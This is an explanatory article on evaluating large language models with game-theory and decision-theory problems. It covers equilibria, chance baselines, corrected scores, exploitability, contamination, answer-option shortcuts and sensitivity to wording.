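# Large language models and strategic economic reasoning: test results, chance baselines and sensitivity to prompt wording

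## Games, choices and the two kinds of test

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on a very large amount of text. It can therefore answer questions, hold a conversation or work through a task described in words. To study how these models make decisions, researchers use problems from two branches of economics. Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and decision theory deals with choices whose results depend on chance. The problems are numerical, so a tester can give the same one to many models many times and compare the answers with a calculated solution or with each other.

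The interest is largely practical, since companies want models to buy, set prices, negotiate and give advice. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), a set of economic tests for models that act on their own, cites plans at two companies. Visa's chief executive spoke in 2025 of agents that would buy on a customer's behalf, and JPMorgan Chase plans to use AI to decide shareholder votes. The only figure it lists for actual use is that 5.9% of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude relate to business or finance. Experiments have gone further than practice. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies in which models haggle, bid at auctions and set prices. In one of them, pricing agents arrived on their own at prices above the competitive level. In the experiment of *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants could hand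 their economic choices to an AI agent that worked from their written instructions or to one that worked from examples of their own choices, and they often misjudged which agent matched them better.

### A game and its equilibrium

A game here is any situation in which a player's best action depends on what the others do. A payoff matrix is a table showing what each player receives for every combination of actions. *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, Cai and Panigrahi's (2010) notes on a lecture by Constantinos Daskalakis, gives an example in which two election candidates each pick a campaign theme without knowing the other's pick. The payoffs are millions of voters gained, with the row player's gain listed first.

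| | Column 1: morality | Column 2: tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: economy | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2: society | −2, 2 | 1, −1 |

Each candidate's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum and the row player's payoffs (3, −1; −2, 1) are enough to describe it.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. The row player's best response to column 1 is row 1, which yields 3, compared with −2 for row 2. The best response to column 2 is row 2, which yields 1, compared with −1 for row 1. An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Neither row is dominated here, because each is better against one of the columns.

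A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. No pair of fixed actions in this game is an equilibrium. If the players start at row 1 and column 1, the column player gains by moving to column 2. The row player then gains by moving to row 2, the column player by returning to column 1, and the row player by returning to row 1, where the cycle starts again. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are rules for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

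The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the row player picks row 1 with probability *p*. The row player's expected value is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, against column 1 and −*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 2*p*, against column 2. An opponent who knows *p* will pick whichever column leaves the row player with less, so the row player should choose *p* to make the smaller expected value as large as possible. The first value rises with *p* and the second falls, so the best choice is where they are equal. Solving 5*p* − 2 = 1 − 2*p* gives *p* = 3/7, and both expected values are then 1/7.

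The column player can do the same sum. If column 1 has probability *q*, row 1 pays the row player 4*q* − 1 and row 2 pays 1 − 3*q*. These are equal at *q* = 2/7, and again both come to 1/7. The row player can guarantee 1/7 and the column player can prevent anything more, so neither gains by departing from these probabilities. The pair is a Nash equilibrium, and 1/7 is the value of the game to the row player. (Exploitability, the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses, is zero at this point.)

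The two pessimistic calculations give the same value, which is a little surprising because each assumes that the opponent will find out the plan. Zhang and Ding use the same example in *LP Duality and Zero-sum games* to explain why. Each player maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, a problem called a linear programme. The two programmes are duals of each other, so by a standard theorem their optimal values are equal. This holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions.

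Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, rows 1 and 2 both earn 1/7 on average, so a single answer of "row 1" is neither right nor wrong. The tester has to ask for probabilities or watch many rounds. The equilibrium mix is safe, but it isn't always the most profitable strategy. Against an opponent who picks columns by tossing a fair coin, row 1 earns 1 on average and row 2 loses 1/2. The best response is to play row 1 every time, while the equilibrium mix still earns only 1/7.

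### Utility and preference

The payoffs in a matrix stand for utility, a number that measures how strongly a player prefers an outcome to the alternatives. In games where players don't randomise, often only the order of the numbers matters. When chance is involved, the distances between them matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4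 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

A gamble that raises a person's expected wealth can also lower their expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper could not, although the ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats for both. Turning down a gamble with a positive expected value in dollars is therefore a mistake if the tester told the model to maximise expected dollars, but otherwise it may not be.

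In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining an agent's preferences by its choices, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not go that far. The proposal is appealing for language models because a tester can record what a model picks without settling whether it has a mind.

A stated preference is the one a model gives when asked what it would choose or values more. A revealed preference is inferred from what the model does in a concrete task. Researchers differ on what counts as revealed. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models give in reply to general prompts with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and counts the decisions as revealed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also requires the model to act on its choice, so a model that picks the longer version of a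 task must then do it. This stricter rule seems better, because a scenario that ends at the answer has no consequences for the model, and describing the scenario in more detail doesn't seem to change that.

### Prompts, temperature and reasoning

A tester presents a game or a choice to a model in a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt contains the rules, payoffs and instructions, and may ask for a one-word answer. The tester usually writes the payoff matrix as a few sentences or a small table, and has to decide on names, order and story, which the mathematics doesn't specify.

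The model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the sampling temperature, and uses them to draw one token at random. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, while high ones make the probabilities more even. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

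Temperature therefore affects play in games with mixed equilibria. A model that plays the election game perfectly at temperature 1 answers "row 1" with probability 3/7 and "row 2" with probability 4/7. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 3 to 4 become 9 to 16, so the model chooses row 1 only 36% of the time. At zero it answers "row 2" every time, and an opponent who notices can play column 1 and take two million voters a round. This arithmetic holds only for single-token answers. When a model writes out its working first, it draws many tokens before answering, and no simple formula connects the temperature with the final choice. In both cases one reply is one draw, so a tester who wants to know how a model tends to choose has to repeat the question and report the temperature.

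A reasoning model is trained to write out extended working before it answers, which gives it room for calculations like the one that produced 3/7. In the tests by Fish and colleagues, the reasoning model o4-mini ranked third of eight at buying supplies within a budget but only fifth and sixth at the other two tasks. They attribute the difference to how much calculation the buying task requires.

### Skill and preference

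A test of skill has a right answer once the tester has fixed the goal. In the supplies task, for example, the model must find the purchases that equip the most workers within a budget. The tester can compute the best possible plan, and the score is the model's result divided by that optimum. A model that scores 0.9 has done better than one that scores 0.6, whatever the reader's values.

Deciding what a test should reward can take more care than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a game that pays each player 10 if both pick their first action, 1 if both pick their second, and nothing otherwise. Both matching pairs of actions are Nash equilibria, so a test that rewards "equilibrium play" would give full marks to two players who earn 1 each when they could have earned 10 each.

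A test of preference has no right answer. When a manager assigns tasks, giving them all to the fastest workers gets more done, but sharing them out is more equal. Fish and colleagues built a test around this choice and call it a litmus test, because the score shows how a model trades off efficiency against equality without grading it. A tester can still judge whether the model's choices are coherent and stable.

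A model's choices are coherent if they fit together as if one ranking or utility function produced them. The standard argument for coherence is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. She walks into a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she is willing to pay at every step, whatever she has already paid, and a critic can deny that. Some failures of coherence are also less serious than others. Someone who cannot taste one grain of sugar will be indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next in a long row, but still clearly prefer the first cup to the last or the last to the first. If a tester lets models answer "no preference", we should expect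 some harmless inconsistencies of this kind. A cycle of strict preferences is much stronger evidence that no single ranking produced the answers.

A model's choices are stable if it makes the same choice when it is asked the same question again, in either the same words or different ones. If its choices change when the prompt is reworded but the options and payoffs stay the same, the model shows wording sensitivity.

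Tests of preference need to be paired with tests of skill. If a model produces a slow and unequal allocation of tasks, it may have struck an odd balance between efficiency and equality, or it may just be bad at allocating tasks. A model that cannot maximise efficiency when that is its only goal cannot meaningfully trade it off against another. Fish and colleagues therefore also give the model the same or a very similar task with one well-defined goal, and report the result as a competency score alongside a reliability score for coherence.

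The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how easily the two kinds of test run together. The police hold two suspects separately and offer each the same deal. If one confesses and the other refuses, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess they get five years each, and if both refuse they get two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns the sentences into these payoffs:

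| | Other confesses | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Refuse | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

A suspect who confesses gets a payoff of 2 instead of 0 if the other confesses, and 4 instead of 3 if the other refuses. Refusing is therefore strictly dominated, so mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet both suspects would do better if both refused, with 3 each instead of 2.

A model that always refuses in this game scores zero on a test of equilibrium play and gets a perfect score on a test of the best joint outcome. Fish and colleagues point out that published tests differ in this way, with some treating "rational" play as good performance and others treating cooperation as good performance. Two papers can therefore report opposite verdicts on a model that gave the same answers in both.

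The score also doesn't show why the model refused. It may have missed the dominance argument, which is a failure of skill, or it may give weight to the other suspect's sentence. If the payoffs are treated as points and a player values the other's points as much as its own, refusing is worth 6 and confessing 4 against a partner who refuses, and both are worth 4 against a partner who confesses. Refusing is then never worse and sometimes better. A player with those values who refuses has reasoned correctly, since expected utility theory does not require selfishness. A tester can separate the two explanations by telling the model to maximise its own points, or by asking it directly which action earns it more points in each column.

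A similar dispute arose when the game was new. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection, the move that corresponds to confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts John Nash's reply that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Over many rounds a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, which makes it a different game. A prompt that omits the number of rounds therefore leaves the right answer open, even for a tester who is sure that equilibrium play is the goal.

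## Choosing what to compare a score with

Suppose a model gets 40% on a test of game theory. If each question has two options, that is less than the 50% expected from guessing. If each has ten, it is four times the score expected from guessing, but still poor if a one-line rule gets 90%. Testers mostly compare scores with those of random choice, a simple rule, equilibrium or optimal play, or people. Comparison with random choice shows whether luck could explain the score. A simple rule shows how much of the task a program can do without strategic reasoning. Equilibrium or optimal play shows how much the model could still improve, and human play shows whether it behaves like a person, which is not always the tester's aim.

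### Random choice in multiple-choice tests

The chance baseline is the score expected from choosing at random among the permitted answers, which is 1/*k* for a question with *k* options. To compare tests with different numbers of options, testers usually convert accuracy *a* and chance *c* into a corrected score, (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The formula assumes that a model answers a share *s* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, and solving for *s* gives the corrected score. A model with 55% accuracy on four-option questions scores (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.4, as if it answered 40% of them correctly without guessing. Random guessing scores 0 on average, getting every answer right scores 1, and getting every answer wrong scores −1/(*k* − 1).

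The same correction goes by several names. *None of the Others* (2025), a study of memorisation in multiple-choice tests, calls it Cohen's kappa. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, calls it chance-adjusted accuracy and applies it question by question, because the number of options varies. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options, which is only roughly right. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses, gets 50% right and a corrected score of 1/3 without knowing any of the answers.

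Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) give a different formula in *STEER*, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on economic rationality. They subtract chance accuracy from the model's accuracy and divide by chance accuracy. They state that the result lies between −1 and 1, but that is true only for questions with two options. With four options, a perfect model scores (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3.

The error can change a ranking when a tester averages scores across tests. Suppose model A gets 100% on a two-option test and 50% on a four-option test, while model B gets 50% and 80%. STEER's stated formula gives A an average of 1 and B an average of 1.1, which ranks B higher. The usual correction gives A 0.67 and B 0.37. *STEER-ME*, the follow-up on microeconomics (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1/(*k* − 1) for a wrong one, which averages out to the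 usual correction. Both papers call their measure "normalized accuracy", but their figures are not comparable without conversion.

The chance score also depends on the question format and on how the guesser is assumed to answer. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) turns some five-option questions into five yes/no questions and gives credit only if the model answers all five correctly. A guesser who tosses a coin for each one succeeds 3.1% of the time, compared with 20% in the original format. A guesser who answers "yes" to each with a probability of 20%, because one option in five is right, succeeds 8.2% of the time.

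### How lucky a guesser can be

A guesser rarely gets exactly the chance score. *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (2025) uses the binomial distribution to work out how much guessers' scores vary. If the chance score is *c*, the standard error of a guesser's accuracy on *n* questions is √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). For 100 four-option questions this is √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or 4.3 percentage points. A score of 30% is only 1.2 standard errors above chance, and about 15% of guessers would do at least as well, so it is little evidence of skill. On 1,000 questions the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and a score of 30% is strong evidence of skill because only about 2 guessers in 10,000 would reach it.

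Luck affects a score more when a tester tries several prompts and reports the best result. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. If one guesser has probability *F* of scoring at or below a given mark, the probability that all *t* do so is *F*ᵗ. On the 100-question test above, one guesser has about an 85% chance of scoring below 30%, so the probability that at least one of ten reaches 30% is about 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. With two options per question, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average.

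Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts per task on six small models from 2023 and 2024. In 255 of 288 experiments the best prompt beat ordinary chance, but in 56 of those it did no better than the best of the random guessers. The models were weak even then, so this proportion is weak evidence about current ones, but comparison with the best guesser is still needed whenever someone reports the best of several attempts.

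These calculations treat every question as independent evidence. Raman and colleagues made the STEER-ME questions by filling each template with random numbers twenty times. A true guesser would guess afresh each time, but a model with no skill might repeat the same mistake or lucky habit in all twenty versions. In the extreme case, 1,000 questions from 50 templates provide only as much evidence as 50 independent questions, so the standard error is 6.1 points and a score of 30% is unremarkable again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error.

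Differences between models' scores can also be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for testing such differences, reanalyses a public comparison of several models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Scores above and below chance

On a long enough test, even a tiny advantage over chance is statistically significant. STEER has 24,500 questions. If they all had four options, a score of 26% would be 3.6 standard errors above chance, but the corrected score would be only 0.013. The tester could be confident both that the model wasn't guessing at random and that it could hardly do the task.

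A model can also beat chance by favoring one option. If "B" is the right answer to 40% of the questions, a model that always answers "B" scores 40%. In one version of STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues guard against this by replacing one option with "No other option is correct". They make that the right answer to one question in every *k*, where *k* is the number of options, so a model that always picks it gets exactly the chance score.

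The chance baseline in a game can be high, because few moves are legal and several may be equally good. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three fairly small models play five games with hidden information, including simple forms of poker. They asked each model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or position, and checked whether its move was a best response to that belief. The models put between 39% and 53% of their probability on best responses. Random moves would have scored 36% to 38%, so the results show less understanding than they might seem to show without that comparison.

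In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which equilibrium play varied with the situation, the model always made the same move. Its score then depended on how often that move happened to be right. When Kingston and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's move did respond to the situation, the three models' margins over chance were 0.19, 0.17 and −0.04.

A score far below chance is more informative than a score at chance. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shuffles the order of the two actions, and marks confessing as correct. A model that never confesses scores 0. A guesser would score 0 only once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts on average, so the model can evidently tell the actions apart and is choosing by some standard other than the tester's. It may have a bias or a different goal, or the answer key may be wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma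 in LLMs* (2026), which measures how often a model's answers agree with its own later evaluations, similarly interprets negative corrected scores as systematic disagreement.

The first explanation to rule out for a below-chance score is invalid replies. If a model replies with something that isn't one of the options, the tester marks it wrong, and enough such replies will push the score below chance. Raman and colleagues therefore score STEER-ME on the permitted options alone when they have access to the model's probabilities, and report the share of invalid replies separately.

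### Exploitability

An answer key doesn't work for a game like the election game, where either row can be part of equilibrium play. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, instead ask the model for both players' probabilities and calculate the exploitability of the pair. If *A* is the payoff matrix and *p* and *q* are the row and column players' probabilities, exploitability is

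max (*Aq*) − min (*pA*).

The first term is the most that the row player could earn against *q*. The second is the lowest payoff the column player could leave the row player with, given *p*. The row player's gain from switching is the first term minus the current payoff, and the column player's gain is the current payoff minus the second term. When the gains are added, the current payoff cancels, leaving the first term minus the second.

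Nie and colleagues then divide by twice the payoff range, so that games with large and small payoffs are comparable. In the election game the payoffs run from −2 to 3, so the range is 5 and the divisor is 10.

If both candidates choose by coin toss, the row player earns 1 from row 1 and loses 1/2 from row 2 against the column player's mix, so the first term is 1. The row player's mix gives a payoff of 1/2 against column 1 and 0 against column 2, so the second term is 0. Exploitability is therefore 1, or 0.10 after dividing by 10.

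Now suppose each candidate picks the fixed action with the smallest worst-case loss. The row player picks row 1, which can lose at most 1, while row 2 can lose 2. The column player picks column 2, which can lose at most 1, while column 1 can lose 3. The row player then gets −1 but could earn 1 by switching to row 2. Exploitability is 1 − (−1) = 2, or 0.20.

| Strategies | Row player's gain from switching | Column player's gain from switching | Total | Divided by 10 |
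|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss by both | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Safest fixed action by both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Row 2 and column 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |

Nie and colleagues count an answer as a success if its normalised exploitability is below 0.10. If both players toss a coin in the election game, the figure is exactly 0.10, so the pair of strategies just fails. If the column player instead picks column 1 with probability 0.49, the figure drops to 0.096 and the pair passes, even though the equilibrium probability for column 1 is 0.29.

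The pass mark of 0.10 is more lenient than it looks. The first term of the formula cannot exceed the largest payoff in the matrix, and the second cannot be less than the smallest, so exploitability is never more than the payoff range. The score is exploitability divided by twice that range, so the worst possible score is 0.5, and the pass mark is a fifth of that. Nie and colleagues also give the model four attempts and count the best, so its result should be compared with the best of four random strategies. The number of attempts matters, since one of their trained models passed 61% of 5×5 games with four attempts and 33% with one.

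Random mixing, which plays every action with equal probability, can pass every game in a test. With payoffs drawn from a normal distribution, it passed 33% of 8×8 games, 63% of 12×12 games and all of the 20×20 games, with 30 games of each size. In a large random matrix, the rows have similar average payoffs, so a player facing a uniform mix gains little by switching. With whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9, random mixing passed only 10% of 20×20 games. The difference probably arises because the gain from switching is divided by the payoff range, and a normal distribution produces a few extreme payoffs that widen that range. A tester who reports a pass rate should therefore run random mixing on the same games.

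Papers also report exploitability in different ways. *StratFormer* (2026), which describes a poker program that learns to exploit weak opponents, reports the average per player, which is half the total used here. Three papers using different conventions could report the exploitability of the coin-tossing candidates as 1, 0.5 and 0.10.

### Simple rules and built-in baselines

Choosing the safest fixed action does badly in the election game but well on average. It passed in 72% of the random 2×2 games that Nie and colleagues used, compared with 18% for uniform mixing and 34% for an untrained model. It does well because most of these games don't require mixing. If the four payoffs are different and in random order, a 2×2 game lacks an equilibrium in fixed actions only when the two largest payoffs lie on a diagonal, which happens a third of the time. In the other two-thirds, the safest fixed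 actions are the equilibrium. A model could therefore get a respectable score without being able to mix, so the tester should separately report results for the games that require mixing.

Some scores include a baseline in their formula. In the scheduling task designed by Fish and colleagues, the model assigns workers to tasks without being able to see what either side prefers. After each attempt it learns of some blocking pairs, meaning a worker and a task that would both rather have each other than their current match. The score is

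1 − (blocking pairs in the final assignment)/(average number in a random assignment).

Suppose a random assignment has 40 blocking pairs on average. A model that leaves none scores 1, one that leaves 10 scores 0.75, one that leaves 40 scores 0, and one that leaves 50 scores −0.25. This score has the same form as the correction for multiple choice, (*x* − *r*)/(*o* − *r*), where *x* is the model's result, *r* the random result and *o* the best possible one.

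Some scores are negative. GPT-4o averaged −4.5 on a scale of 100 at medium difficulty, though with twelve runs this may be no different from random assignment.

For buying supplies and setting prices, Fish and colleagues divide the model's result by the optimum without first subtracting the result of random choices. Zero then means that the model achieved nothing, and a player choosing at random might score well above zero. A score of 0.4 for supplies therefore doesn't represent the same degree of skill as 0.4 for scheduling.

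The scheduling task also has a natural simple rule, which goes back to the computer scientist Donald Knuth in 1976: pick one of the reported blocking pairs at random and match them. Fish and colleagues ran this rule for as many rounds as the models had. It scored 100 at the basic level, 98.1 at medium and 76.0 at the hardest, where it beat six of the eight models. A model that scores 45 at the hardest level is far better than random but still worse than the rule. The rule is a more demanding comparison than chance, and it is fair because it uses only information that the models also receive.

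On a leaderboard, zero can instead mean average for the models tested. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play newly generated betting games against each other, and scaled the ratings to add up to zero. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was rated 2.56 chips per game below average. If it had been left out and the gaps between the other models had stayed the same, every other rating would have been about 0.23 lower. Gemma 4 31B, at +0.05, would have dropped from just above average to below it.

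### Equilibrium play and best responses

An equilibrium opponent is an attractive standard because it doesn't depend on which models take part. But a player may lose nothing by making mistakes against it. In the election game, tossing a coin or picking row 2 every time does as well against it as the equilibrium mix. The test works better in games where some moves are plainly bad. In 27 games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The leading models had evidently learned to avoid bad moves, but breaking even doesn't prove that they were playing the equilibrium. They rarely randomised as an equilibrium player does, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to the same situation.

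Equilibrium play can also lose money to a weak opponent. In one three-card game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium, which requires a player with the lowest card to bluff with probability 9/13. Llama 3.3 70B called every time, and Astra lost six chips on each bluff. A test that measures exploitability would not penalise those bluffs, but a test that counts chips would. Neither test is wrong, since Astra could not learn in a single deal with an unknown opponent that its bluffs would always be called.

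When the opponent's strategy is fixed and known to the tester, the best response is the natural optimum to compare a score with. Shadarevian and colleagues use a scale on which the worst response scores 0 and the best scores 1. They warn that 0.5 is not neutral performance. The average score for random choice depends on the payoffs. It is 0.33 if three actions earn 0, 0 and 10, but 0.63 if they earn 0, 9 and 10. Llama's score of 0.53 on this scale therefore doesn't show that it played slightly better than random.

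### People

A model can score well against optimal play and badly against human play, or the reverse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of people refuse to confess in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that always confesses scores 100% for equilibrium play, but its refusal rate is 40 points below the human rate. A model that refuses 40% of the time matches the human rate but scores only 60% for equilibrium play, ten points more than choosing at random would.

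Raman and colleagues leave this choice to the user of STEER, who can reward a model for being as rational as possible or for being as human as possible, biases included. One group of their questions concerns the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. A company that wants a model to manage its projects should prefer one that ignores sunk costs, but a researcher who wants models to stand in for human participants in an experiment should want them to commit the fallacy about as often as people do.

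A human baseline is also harder to specify than an optimum. People's choices may depend on their experience with the game, the stakes and the instructions, so the comparison is only fair if people and models face the same task in the same words. Different patterns of choices can produce the same average. A refusal rate of 40% could mean that four in ten people always refuse, or that everyone refuses four times in ten. Repeated answers from one model might match the rate without reproducing the differences between people. A tester can check for those differences by following each participant's choices across several games.

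## Testing with written problems and checking for recall

In a written test, a tester gives the model a problem and marks its reply against an answer worked out beforehand. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they cover a wide range of problems. However, the model's training text may have included the same problem or one much like it. A model that has memorized the solution gets the same mark as one that calculates it, but may fail if the numbers change.

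### Building a test from small skills

Raman and colleagues built STEER by dividing rational decision-making into 64 elements, and they tested 49 of them. An element is a narrow skill, such as working with probabilities, choosing consistently among gambles or finding a best response. Many elements depend on others. To solve the election game, for example, a model must do arithmetic with fractions, use the results to calculate expected values and compare those to find best responses. If it passes on best responses but fails on equilibria, the tester knows roughly where its reasoning goes wrong. If it also fails on arithmetic, its equilibrium score is weak evidence about its strategic reasoning. Grade levels also help locate failures within an element by separating easy questions from hard ones.

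STEER was too large to write by hand, so the team had GPT-4 Turbo produce templates and checked a sample, of which 98.54% were valid. An error rate of 1.5% is harmless if the faulty questions are spread evenly, but if they all fell in five of 49 equally large elements, about 14% of the questions in those five would be faulty. There is some reason to worry about such clustering, because *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a paper on training a model on economic problems, calls STEER's game-theory questions "noisier" and supplements them with payoff matrices from another dataset.

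Raman and colleagues tested fourteen models from early 2024 on STEER. Those with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did not reliably beat guessing. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to chance on best-response questions and stayed there on the elements that build on them. Faulty questions may have lowered its score a little, but a competent model would score at chance only if a great many questions were faulty.

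A high score on STEER would be harder to interpret today. *Reasoning Like an Economist* draws on about 600,000 STEER questions in 48 categories, and a model trained on such questions could do well on the test without improving at anything else.

### What the answer options give away

STEER-ME, the follow-up, covers 58 elements of microeconomics in which nobody acts strategically, such as a shopper's choices at fixed prices. Raman and colleagues wrote the first templates by hand. GPT-4o then rewrote them for up to ten settings, such as medicine or sport, and five perspectives, such as "you" or "she", and the team corrected its versions. A program filled in sensible random numbers and computed the answers. The scores did not change when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions instead, so GPT-4o probably gained nothing from answering questions in its own style.

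The study covered 27 models, though not all were tested on the same elements. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the most accurate on all 13 elements it was tested on. Every other model did poorly on some elements, and results were worst on questions about maximising profit.

One of these concerns a wallet maker who has 3.3 units of capital and must decide how much to add. Capital of *K* produces 3.97*K*^0.45 wallets, the expected price is 2.7436, future revenue counts for 37% of its face value, and adding *x* units costs *x*². The owner should therefore choose *x* to maximise

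0.37 × 2.7436 × 3.97 × (3.3 + *x*)^0.45 − *x*².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.81 × (3.3 + *x*)^(−0.55) = 2*x*, which holds at about *x* = 0.44. But the question offers four options: 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09. A model can answer it without calculus by putting each option into the formula, which gives 7.10, 7.01, 6.64 and 6.97, and picking the largest, as GPT-4o did. Every correct answer to a profit question that the team spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this shortcut.

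The team then hid the options until the model had finished reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on profit questions fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In another version, models had to give a number without seeing any options. None of the models tested this way, which did not include o1-preview, got more than 10% right, even though answers within about 2% of the correct value were accepted. This version is harder than the one with hidden options mainly because a model that reaches a wrong number can no longer pick the nearest option.

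Free-response answers also show how a model goes wrong. One element tests whether a model can find the cheapest purchases that reach a given level of satisfaction. GPT-4o often worked out the most satisfying purchases for a given budget instead, which is the more familiar textbook problem. This mistake accounted for 51.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 23.4% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. It looks a lot like recall, and a user who can't check the answer could easily miss it.

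Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, repeated the comparison with newer models on fifteen benchmarks, including STEER-ME. They measured how much a model gains from seeing answer options beyond what it would gain by guessing. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options would reach 70% on four-option questions by guessing the rest. If it scores 90%, it has gained 20 points more than guessing would give it.

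Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, since it answered 77.34% of free-response questions correctly and could gain at most 22.66 points. These figures pool all fifteen benchmarks, most of which are unrelated to economics, so o3's 77.34% is not a STEER-ME score.

Picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Reasoning models also found clues in the options. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 13 points above guessing when it saw the options but not the question. Hiding the options at first doesn't solve the problem, because a reasoning model starts reasoning again once they appear. For numerical problems, it is therefore better to ask for a free answer and have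 a program mark it.

### Changing the text around a problem

Changing a question's setting made little difference to most STEER-ME scores, with some large exceptions. On questions about two theorems on the efficiency of markets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 66 percentage points more accurate when the story was about consumer goods than when it was about technology. Raman and colleagues suggest that mentioning apples and mugs leads a model to treat the question as an economics exercise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a question about total demand also rose from 38% to 72% when the correct answer had six digits instead of five, perhaps because a large answer among the options made it more likely to multiply by the number of consumers.

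In the NeurIPS summary, Raman and colleagues describe systematic limits in how well models cope with changes of text. "Systematic" seems a little strong for changes of setting, where the effect was concentrated in a few elements.

For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote sixty graduate microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have trained on them. He made a second version of each problem with a passage that looked relevant but left the answer unchanged, typically 37 words in a problem of 226. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request to explain the answer, five times each at temperature zero.

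The models got 58.7% of the clean problems right on average, ranging from 27.4% to 83.4%. Akimitsu left out two models because of their cost, so 83.4% may understate what the best available models could do. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the worst affected lost 27.3 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models that cannot. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points but didn't reduce the loss caused by the irrelevant passage. The models also tended to rate the problems with the passage as easier than the clean ones.

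Akimitsu presents the design as a test of whether accuracy comes from recall or calculation. It rules out one kind of contamination, because a model that wasn't trained on the clean problem wasn't trained on the altered one either. But the alteration can also lead a model that does calculate to use the wrong numbers, so the 12-point loss is better evidence of distractibility than of recall.

### Telling calculation from recall

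A more direct check is to change a familiar game so that recall and calculation lead to different answers. The table shows four such changes to the Prisoner's Dilemma, for a model instructed to maximise its own points.

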